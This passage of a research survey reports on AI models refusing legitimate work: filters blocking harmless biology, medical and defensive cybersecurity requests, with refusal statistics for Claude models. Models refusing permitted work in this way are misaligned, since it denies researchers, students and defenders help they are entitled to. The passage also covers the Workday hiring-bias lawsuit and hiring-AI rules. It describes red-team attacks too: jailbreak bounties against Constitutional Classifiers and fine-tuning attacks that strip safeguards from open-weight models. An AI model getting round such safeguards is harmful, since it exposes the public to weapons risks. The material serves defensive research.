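### Mobley v. Workday

Applicants can also sue. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a large vendor of hiring software, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Local Law 144 does not require audits for age or disability bias, and it puts no duty on vendors.

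In May 2025, the federal court in Northern California gave preliminary approval for older applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, the judge allowed claims under California law to proceed because Workday is headquartered in the state, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to end the collective age claim and to reject proposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings. Workday argues that its customers make the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. It also says the applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that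 hadn't.

That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected anyway and a biased tool would change only some of the decisions. The lack of evidence about who was scored is a bigger obstacle for the applicants. The notices Local Law 144 requires would help with this problem if employers sent them. The data Workday handed over also contains no ages, so the applicants' expert did not analyze age.

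The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. The court has not yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Unlike a city audit, a lawsuit can lead to compensation and force a company to hand over internal records, but the Workday case has already taken more than three years.

### Duties elsewhere

Other US states have emphasized outcomes and disclosure more than audits. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees when they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). As of June 2026, the state had postponed its detailed rules on these notices. Connecticut's new law prevents employers from using an automated tool as a defense against a discrimination claim, but lets courts consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias. According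 to Cunningham and Witt, the law's rules for hiring tools start on October 1, 2027, while Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, gives October 1, 2026 as the start of the ban on the defense.

Colorado's duties for hiring systems are due to start on January 1, 2027, according to the IT company's post. The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, bias checks on training data, and human oversight. The Act originally set these duties to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. Unlike Local Law 144, the EU's rules put many of the duties on the company that develops the system.

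## Constitutional Classifiers: filtering what goes into and comes out of a model

Unlike a bias audit, which identifies problems for someone else to fix, a content filter acts on each exchange as it happens. One of the best-documented filters is Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers are separate models that check Claude's input and output, in addition to Claude's own training to refuse such requests.

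### From written rules to a trained filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first system, which starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block. The chemical weapons version forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, but permits explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications. The permitted categories are essential for limiting false refusals, because the classifier has to learn to distinguish ordinary chemistry from forbidden content.

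Anthropic turned these rules into classifiers in four steps:

1. A model without safety training wrote requests covering every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Other programs translated and paraphrased these examples or rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model invented further attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
4. Anthropic fine-tuned two language models on the results, along with a pool of ordinary harmless text. One became the input classifier and the other the output classifier.

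Users see the text as Claude writes it, so the output classifier has to assess an answer before it is complete. At each token t, it estimates the probability p_t that the complete answer will be harmful. If p_t exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer.

A single high estimate is therefore enough to cut off a harmless answer. To prepare the classifier for this, the training gradually replaces each estimate with the highest one so far:

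(1 − ω) · p_t + ω · max(p₁, …, p_t).

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Using the maximum from the start could make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would affect the update.

### How the first system performed

The system's best-known results come from two different versions. Testers spent over 3,000 hours attacking a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. The low refusal rates were measured on a later version, which those testers did not attack.

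#### The prototype

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 active participants spent 4,720 hours trying to find one, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The most successful tester got six answers with detail similar to the unguarded model's, across all of that tester's reports.

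Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting detailed help with each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting help with all ten would be 0.6%. This is only an illustration, since a skilled attacker could fill some gaps from other sources.

The researchers also reran a sample of the testers' prompts with different defenses. The attack success rate was about 14% with Claude's safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers.

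#### The updated version

For the updated version, Anthropic used smaller classifiers, expanded the list of permitted content and narrowed the forbidden content to chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports a test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The attack success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them.

The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals, 19 in the sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant. The narrower rules probably account for part of the low rate, because the same improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic when Anthropic applied it to the prototype's broader rules.

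The 4.4% comes from prompts prepared in advance, although Anthropic designed some of them to defeat classifiers. A public challenge in February 2025 let people adapt their attacks to the system. The 339 participants who passed at least one of its eight questions about chemical weapons spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days. By the end of the week four people had, one with a universal jailbreak and another with one that was borderline universal.

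The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways, because an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. But real attackers could take much longer. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's bounty program has also produced a universal jailbreak, which the company patched.

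### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., January 2026) presents a redesigned system. Further testing had shown that checking inputs and outputs separately missed some harmful exchanges, so the new design checks them together. It also uses two methods to reduce computation.

#### Judging the answer together with the question

An answer can look harmless when read without the question. The redesigned system therefore uses an exchange classifier, which checks the user's prompt and then repeatedly scores the answer in the context of that prompt as it is generated. This uses about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers because a larger model now processes the answer.

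Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The rate fell by more than half, but with so few attacks the difference could be chance. If both systems were equally robust, the exchange classifier would still do at least this well about one time in four.

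#### A cheap first stage

Most exchanges have nothing to do with weapons, so running an expensive classifier on all of them wastes computation. In a two-stage design, a cheap classifier screens everything and escalates suspicious exchanges to a better one. If the stages cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange and the first escalates a share f, the average cost is

c₁ + f · c₂.

Let the second stage cost 1 unit per exchange. In the first version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first stage cost about a third as much and escalated about 10% of exchanges. For 10 million exchanges, the calculation is:

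- First stage: 10,000,000 × 1/3 = 3.33 million units
- Second stage: 1,000,000 × 1 = 1 million units
- Total: 4.33 million units, compared with 10 million for running the second stage on everything

The first stage accounts for 77% of the total, so a cheaper first stage would save the most.

A false alarm in the first stage uses some computation but doesn't cause a refusal, so the developer can set that stage's threshold low. A missed attack is more serious because the better classifier never receives it.

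#### Linear probes

To make the first stage cheaper still, the researchers replaced the separate model with a linear probe. This is a simple formula that uses the activations, the numbers Claude already computes inside its layers as it processes text. At token t, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here ψ_t is the list of activations from all the layers, W contains a learned weight for each activation, and b is a learned constant. The function σ converts the resulting score z to a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 50% and a score of 3 becomes about 95%.

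A probe takes far less computation than a separate model. Cunningham and colleagues use Gemma 3 27B as an example, with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. A probe on all of these activations takes about 2 × 46 × 4,096, or 377,000, arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate model with only 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

Training a probe is less simple because each training label covers a whole exchange, while the harmful part may start halfway through. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening and only one later turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe toward 50% throughout the opening. The researchers instead average the scores over 16 tokens and weight each position's error by

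w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_k/τ),

where z̄_t is the averaged score, the sum covers all positions k, and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Positions with low scores then have little effect, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless without a large penalty. A high score in a harmless exchange, which could cause a false refusal, still brings a heavy penalty.

On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the attack success rate against the best probe was about 1.4%, almost as low as against a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

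#### Combining the parts

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and escalates about 5.5% to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The system then combines their scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

For example, if the probe's score is 2 (88%) and the classifier's is −3 (5%), the combined score is −0.25 (44%). The classifier's low score can therefore offset a false alarm from the probe. Combining the probe and classifier also improves detection because their errors overlap less than those of two separate language models.

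The probe uses almost no compute, so the second stage accounts for nearly all of the total. For 10 million exchanges, the total is 550,000 units, about one-eighth of the earlier 4.33 million. The complete system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

| System | Filter cost compared with older design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Test queries | Traffic refused |
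|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, small model first | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first (final system) | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

#### What testers obtained

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, but no universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the usual detail.

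The system clearly uses much less compute than the older design, but the evidence that it is more robust is weaker. Testers succeeded only once in 198,000 queries, so the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per thousand queries, which is above the 0.019 measured for the older design. The questions and rewards also partly differed between rounds of testing.

A universal jailbreak may exist even if a bounty program finds none. Bounty testers of the earlier two-stage system found no attack that made it answer every question in full detail. Experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the same system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

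Successful attacks can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two types of attack that had worked against the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. An attacker without scientific training might not notice the errors. Other attacks may reduce accuracy less.

### How many harmless requests does a filter refuse?

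Small percentages can still affect many people. The table converts the published rates to counts per 10 million exchanges, assuming that every refused exchange was harmless.

| System | Refusal rate | Refusals per 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | 44% | 4,400,000 |
| Updated method with the prototype's broad rules | 1.74% | 174,000 |
| Updated method, chemical weapons only | 0.38 points added | 38,000 |
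| Older design, as rebuilt for the 2026 comparison | 0.073% | 7,300 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 0.05% | 5,000 |

Anthropic describes the final rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but it is only about a third lower than the rate for the rebuilt older design. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones did.

Because dangerous requests are rare, most refusals may still be mistakes. Suppose 100 of 10 million exchanges are real attempts to get help with a weapon, and the filter catches 95 of them. If it also refuses 5,000 harmless exchanges, about 98% of its refusals are mistakes.

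The average also doesn't show which users are wrongly refused. If 1% of the exchanges were about biology and all 5,000 false refusals fell on them, biology users would have 5% of their exchanges blocked. That may be tolerable for someone with a single question, but not for a scientist who uses the model all day.

### When the rules become broader

The early filters were narrow, which helped keep false refusals low. Anthropic made its filters much broader for Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company was no longer certain that blocking a small set of bioweapons questions was enough, partly because its models had become better at real scientific tasks.

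The new filters covered most requests about biology and chemistry, as well as cybersecurity. They sent flagged requests to an older, weaker Claude model instead of refusing them. This happened in less than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many exchanges, so that rate isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% above, but the broader filters clearly affected far more users.

#### Biology

Some of the overblocking was deliberate. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a safety margin in which the classifier blocks requests that are very likely harmless. Anthropic accepted this so that it could release the model while refining the filter. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports complaints about blocked harmless requests and sessions that stopped partway through a task.

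In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests then went to the weaker model about 85% less often. The change mainly helped people with medical or educational questions. Fable 5 still would not answer professional questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design.

Researchers have continued to report problems with other Claude models. *Asking open models about molecular biology*, a researcher's September 2026 post on bede.im, compared several models on a question about removing human DNA from patient samples, which makes it easier to identify an infection. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, and a molecular biologist scored its answer 75%. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each scored 85%. One question can't show how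 often such refusals happen, but in this case the filter blocked an answer that the researcher could get elsewhere.

#### Cybersecurity

Security work has a similar problem because defenders and attackers often need the same information. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied how language models responded to 2,390 real requests from a US student cyber defense competition. The models refused defensive requests containing security-sensitive keywords 2.72 times as often as neutrally worded requests with the same meaning. These refusals came from the models' own safety training rather than a separate filter, but a filter that relies on such keywords could make the same mistake.

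*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging each request by its likely harm, its defensive value, its technical complexity and how often legitimate users need it. This might reduce the errors caused by filtering on keywords, but it may not distinguish an owner who wants private code scanned for vulnerabilities from someone who has stolen that code.

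Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that an updated model has about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in the company's coding tool. Anthropic also changed the rules to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, so the drop isn't purely due to better accuracy. The filter still diverts requests to write exploits or conduct penetration tests, which are authorized attacks that check a system's defenses.

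Users can work around a false positive more easily if they know about it. Anthropic initially hid Fable 5's safeguards on requests about developing frontier language models. According to Fortune (2026), it later apologized and made them visible, but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

### Verified access for researchers

A filter can't distinguish a hospital researcher from someone planning an attack by the text of an ambiguous request alone. Developers have therefore begun to check users' identities and give approved professionals looser filters.

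OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program lets individuals verify themselves and companies apply for whole teams. OpenAI says its classifiers refuse fewer requests from approved defenders but still restrict those that could enable real-world harm. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that the filters may flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, and says the company wants very few users to need the program. OpenAI notes that approval does not remove every safeguard and that approved users can't resell their access.

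Anthropic runs separate verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Approved users can get Mythos models, which differ from the corresponding Fable models only in their looser safeguards. The newest Mythos model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is available only to vetted organizations. In August 2026, Anthropic had only just enrolled the first participants in its life sciences program, and most researchers in biology and chemistry still had to use its Opus models.

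Verifying users makes sense when the danger of a request depends on who is asking, but it helps only people who can get approved. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organizations could use it. A student or an independent researcher abroad may have an equally good reason to ask but no institution to vouch for them. Approved users could also misuse their access, so their looser filters still need limits.

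### Do filters flag some groups more often?

Older moderation filters often mistook dialect for abuse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews this history. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The same year, Davidson and colleagues found racial bias in classifiers trained on five different datasets. In 2021, another team found that a widely used toxicity scorer rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

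Part of the problem came from the people who labeled the training data. In a 2022 study, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. A classifier trained on their labels would learn the same pattern.

More recent evidence suggests that dialect still affects safety systems, but little of it concerns text filters around current chatbots. *Not Safe for All* (2026) found that dialect differences caused image generators' safety filters to fail. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American English than on mainstream English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) still relied on earlier research for its claim that harmful-content detectors disproportionately flag African American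 English.

These results may not apply to Constitutional Classifiers. An insult filter can mistake a dialect word for abuse, but dialect has no obvious connection with making a nerve agent. The classifiers' training examples also come from written rules rather than annotators' opinions about offensive speech. But if those examples contain little dialect, the classifiers could be less accurate on it.

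An auditor could test this by submitting the same harmless questions in two dialects, as in the paired résumé audits. If the filter is very accurate, the test would need a very large sample. Suppose the filter refuses 0.05% of questions in one dialect and 0.1% in the other, and never refuses both versions of a question. The formula for paired audits gives about 47,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Choosing questions close to the filter's boundary would reduce that number, but the result would be less representative of ordinary use.

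### Harms and models the filter doesn't cover

Constitutional Classifiers block only what their rules describe. A filter for weapons content won't stop a chatbot from insulting a teenager, helping with a scam or rejecting a job applicant because of her name. Developers can write rules for other harms, but context often matters more in those cases, so the false refusal rate could be much higher than 0.05%.

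Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the classifiers, like any external filter. They can leave out a probe just as easily, because it uses the model's activations but doesn't change its weights. Developers of open models therefore need protection in the weights themselves, which is one reason to filter the training data.

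## Removing dangerous text from the training data

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without external filters and fine-tune away its refusals. Most safeguards designed to survive such fine-tuning have failed within a few hundred training steps. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed text about dangerous biology before pretraining, so that the model would have little to reveal even without safeguards. Differential privacy would not achieve this, because the same knowledge appears in many documents.

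### How the filter works

The researchers filtered out knowledge that is related to bioweapons but fairly harmless in itself, which let them publish their models and code. Their training data had two parts. The main phase used 410 million web documents, and a shorter final phase used a richer mixture that included many scientific papers. The filter works as follows:

1. An LLM extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the hazardous topics. After discarding terms that were common elsewhere, the researchers had a blocklist of 6,178.
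2. A program searched every document for these terms and accepted any document with fewer than two. It flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase.
3. A small language model, fine-tuned as a classifier on about 198,000 labeled documents, read the flagged documents and returned those it scored as safe. In the final phase, this cut the share removed to 4.96%.

The strong filter removes everything that step 2 flags. The weak filter does the same in the main phase but adds step 3 in the final phase. Searching for words takes almost no computation. The weak filter added 0.61% to the computation needed to train the model, and a version that used the classifier in both phases added 0.83%.

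### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained a separate 6.9-billion-parameter model on each version of the data, using 550 billion tokens each time. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test. Test-taking tricks work well on it (always choosing the longest answer scores 46%), so the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the choices alone. They also ran a version that hides the choices and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer.

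| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, choices shown | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazardous biology, choices hidden | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 76.4% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| LAMBADA, the last word of a passage | 47.1% | 54.1% | 47.3% |
| HellaSwag, the sensible continuation | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.9% |

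Guessing gives 25% on the hazardous questions, and both filtered models did little better than that with the choices hidden. With the choices shown, the weak filter removed only half of the model's 18-point advantage over guessing. The filter may have missed some hazardous knowledge, or the model may have been ruling out implausible answers.

The weak filter caused no measurable loss in general ability, and the strong one lowered the MMLU score by less than two points. But even the unfiltered model wasn't very capable. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 65% on the same hazardous questions when shown the answer choices, so it's unclear how well this filtering would limit a stronger model's performance on them.

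### Retraining on the removed subject

To simulate an attacker, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about 24,000 papers on the hazardous topics. The attack ran for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, while no earlier study in their comparison had gone beyond 3,000 steps. The filtered models learned some of the material but still scored below the unfiltered model at the end.

Safeguards added after pretraining did much worse. Circuit breaking, for example, trains a model so that dangerous subjects scramble its internal activity. A small amount of retraining returned the protected model to roughly the unfiltered model's score. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid the protection, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions did not rise.

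305 million tokens is not much, about 0.06% of what the model saw in pretraining, and the attack took 17 hours on two data-center GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to get than compute, since WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. EleutherAI, the research group behind the models, likewise claims only "resistance" in its summary, *Deep Ignorance*, and doesn't expect filtering to withstand an unlimited supply of good data.

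In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the same models in shorter runs. They dispute that the missing information explains the models' resistance, because the filtered model's advantage could disappear under different attack conditions.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Its filtered 1-billion-parameter model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. This doesn't directly contradict the 305 million tokens above, because prediction error is an average over all words and can recover as a model picks up medical vocabulary and style, before it has learned the facts needed to answer questions. A figure for resistance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

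Glarou and Jaggi made retraining harder by also using some of the removed text during pretraining, in reverse. In simplified form, the two kinds of update are

ordinary step: θ ← θ − η∇L(kept text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + cη∇L(removed text).

Here θ is the model's weights, L its prediction error, η the learning rate and c the strength of the suppression. The first step makes the model better at predicting the kept text, and the second makes it worse at predicting the removed text. One suppression step after every 50 ordinary ones raised the retraining needed to 2.09 million tokens, which is about 20 times as much as with filtering alone but still a small amount of text.

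### Dangerous text in the prompt

Filtering can't stop a model from using information that a user or a search tool adds to its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had an LLM write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers. The filtered models scored close to chance when given only the question. When the prompt also contained the abstract, they scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model.

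The researchers point out that a person with such a tool could find the text without the model. But a novice may also need help understanding it, and a filtered model can apparently still give some of that help.

Circuit breaking partly fills this gap. Models with both safeguards were much worse at using the abstract and better resisted attacks on their internal activity and prompts containing 16 worked examples. But none of the models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

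The researchers also deliberately corrupted the hazardous papers with false information and mixed them into the final training phase. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the model's score on hazardous questions. They suspect that the corrupted papers made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering also seems to work less well against bad behavior than against dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested a model that another group had trained on data without toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder to retrain to comply with harmful requests than an unfiltered model, and it was more vulnerable to prompts full of examples. Their explanation is that a recipe requires precise facts from a few documents, whereas a model can be abusive or compliant without any special knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly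 finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviors.

### Evidence from other developers

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic. Researchers there compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models with and without the flagged documents. The best filter lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on the harmless tests.

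A filter that does well on artificial test documents may not work well on real training data. A large model given written instructions classified the artificial documents most accurately. Yet when the researchers used it to double-check the chosen filter's decisions, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained with no filtering. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. Chen and colleagues did not test retraining.

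No public study appears to have repeated the full *Deep Ignorance* experiment on a much larger model. The best evidence about scale comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, again with medicine as the stand-in, and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them.

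At the largest model size, removing documents left a model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the computation, and removing individual tokens left it no better than one trained with 1/7,000. Both effects grew with model size, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering.

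Refusal training also worked better after token filtering than after document filtering. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

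Some released models have filtered training data, but their developers publish little about it. OpenAI said it filtered the pretraining data of its open-weight model, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge (quoted in Fortune, 2025). EleutherAI complains that no developer of such a model has described how it filtered the data, how much text it removed or how this affected the model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, but left filters tailored to individual harms for future work.

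### Losing legitimate knowledge

The *Deep Ignorance* filters removed a lot of harmless text. Even the weak filter discarded a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, a Wikipedia article on a canceled college basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. It also removed a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, which should be in a medical model's training data.

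The blocklist was broad. When O'Brien and colleagues removed only documents that the classifier scored above 0.5, they lost 0.94% of the main-phase documents instead of 8.42%, so the blocklist alone removed about eight other documents for every one above that score. The researchers accept that their filters probably have high false positive rates and expect that better ones could remove far less.

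General benchmarks can miss the damage from filtering because it falls mostly on neighboring subjects. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive weapons filter hurt chemistry and biology first. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medicine raised the error on biology questions about a third as much as the error on medical questions, while the error on general questions barely changed. Dangerous text may overlap with legitimate knowledge even more in cybersecurity.

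Filtering also restricts the model for every user, including vaccine researchers. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a possible alternative called GRAM, which the company developed with AE Studio. GRAM adds a separate group of neurons for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, only the virology group learns from it. The developer can later delete that group, or keep it for vetted users. With four subjects, one training run yields 16 possible versions of the model.

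In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering, and in a retraining test the knowledge was about as hard to restore. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found similar resistance to retraining with an earlier method of this kind. But Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model, and the tests of GRAM measured text prediction, not performance on real tasks. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

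### Whose text do toxicity filters remove?

Developers filtered web text for obscenity and abuse long before they filtered it for weapons knowledge. *Data Caricatures* (2025) cites a 2021 finding that a common blocklist, used to build the C4 dataset, disproportionately removed African American English. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering methods they found. The filters reduced harmful content but also further reduced the representation of groups vulnerable to discrimination.

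*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tests whether newer systems do the same by comparing four pretraining filters with three recent guardrail models, which developers use to screen chatbot conversations. The table shows how often three of the seven systems flagged sentences that mentioned each group.

| System | Transgender people | Cisgender people | Women | Men |
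|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist of sexual terms | 76.8% | 48.5% | 61.4% | 47.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.1% | 21.5% | 30.1% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3% | 43.6% | 56.5% | 42.1% |

The newer guardrails show the same pattern as the old blocklist, but the other pretraining filters were less consistent. A list of slurs flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than sentences about cisgender people. The C4 blocklist flagged 99.3% of sentences about Central Americans, while two trained classifiers flagged 8.1% and 0.4%.

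These rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four pretraining filters had flagged, so they don't show what share of each group's text across the web a filter would remove. Two student annotators reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the pretraining filters flagged. That figure probably overstates the error rate, because the sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

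A filter for dangerous biology could affect some groups by removing health information. The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist includes elvitegravir, an HIV drug, so it may remove advice about HIV treatment that is especially important to gay and bisexual men. The study's benchmarks would not detect that loss.

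## Applying safety, privacy and fairness defenses to the same model

Like content filters, differential privacy and adversarial training can affect risks they are not meant to address, so a developer who wants a private, robust and fair model has to check how the defenses affect one another. Researchers first studied these interactions in classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and have only recently begun to test them in language models.

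### Side effects in classifiers

DP can reduce accuracy more for small groups than for large ones. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a model to recognize handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s in its training data from 5,851 to 500. Without DP, the model recognized 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s, which were still common. With DP at ε = 6.23, it recognized 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s.

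A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so the 8s provided little signal relative to the noise. Gradients for 8s also started with an average length of 12, compared with less than 3 for the common digits. Clipping to a length of 1 keeps a third of a gradient of length 3 but only a twelfth of one of length 12. Clipping without noise lowered accuracy on 8s only to 93%, so most of the loss appeared when the researchers combined clipping with noise.

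The researchers found a similar pattern in a model that classified tweets as positive or negative. Its training data had 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African American English, and DP reduced accuracy much more on the smaller group. But *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) describes two census datasets on which DP did not consistently reduce accuracy more for the smaller group.

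Adversarial training can make a classifier leak more about its training data. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tested six ways of training image classifiers to resist small, deliberate changes to a picture. All six made it easier to infer whether a given picture was in the training data (membership inference). The attacker's advantage, measured as 2 × (accuracy − 0.5), is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Robust training multiplied this advantage by up to 4.5 on a set of face photographs and up to 3.5 on CIFAR10, a set of everyday images.

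Adversarial training can make it easier to tell which images a model was trained on, likely because it makes the model's predictions stable around each training image, which increases that image's influence on the model. One CIFAR10 classifier trained this way was right on 99% of its training images and 87% of new ones, compared with 100% and 95% for an ordinary classifier. The wider gap in accuracy makes training images easier to distinguish from new ones.

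*SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) suggests that overfitting and memorization explain many such side effects. Differential privacy limits memorization, which hurts groups whose examples are so rare that the model can learn them only by memorizing, while adversarial training makes the model fit its training examples more closely. The paper also notes that generative models overfit relatively little, so the classifier results may not apply to LLMs. *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for testing these interactions, adds that adversarial training can make classifiers less fair and that nobody has yet comprehensively evaluated the underlying factors.

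### Does DP make language models more biased?

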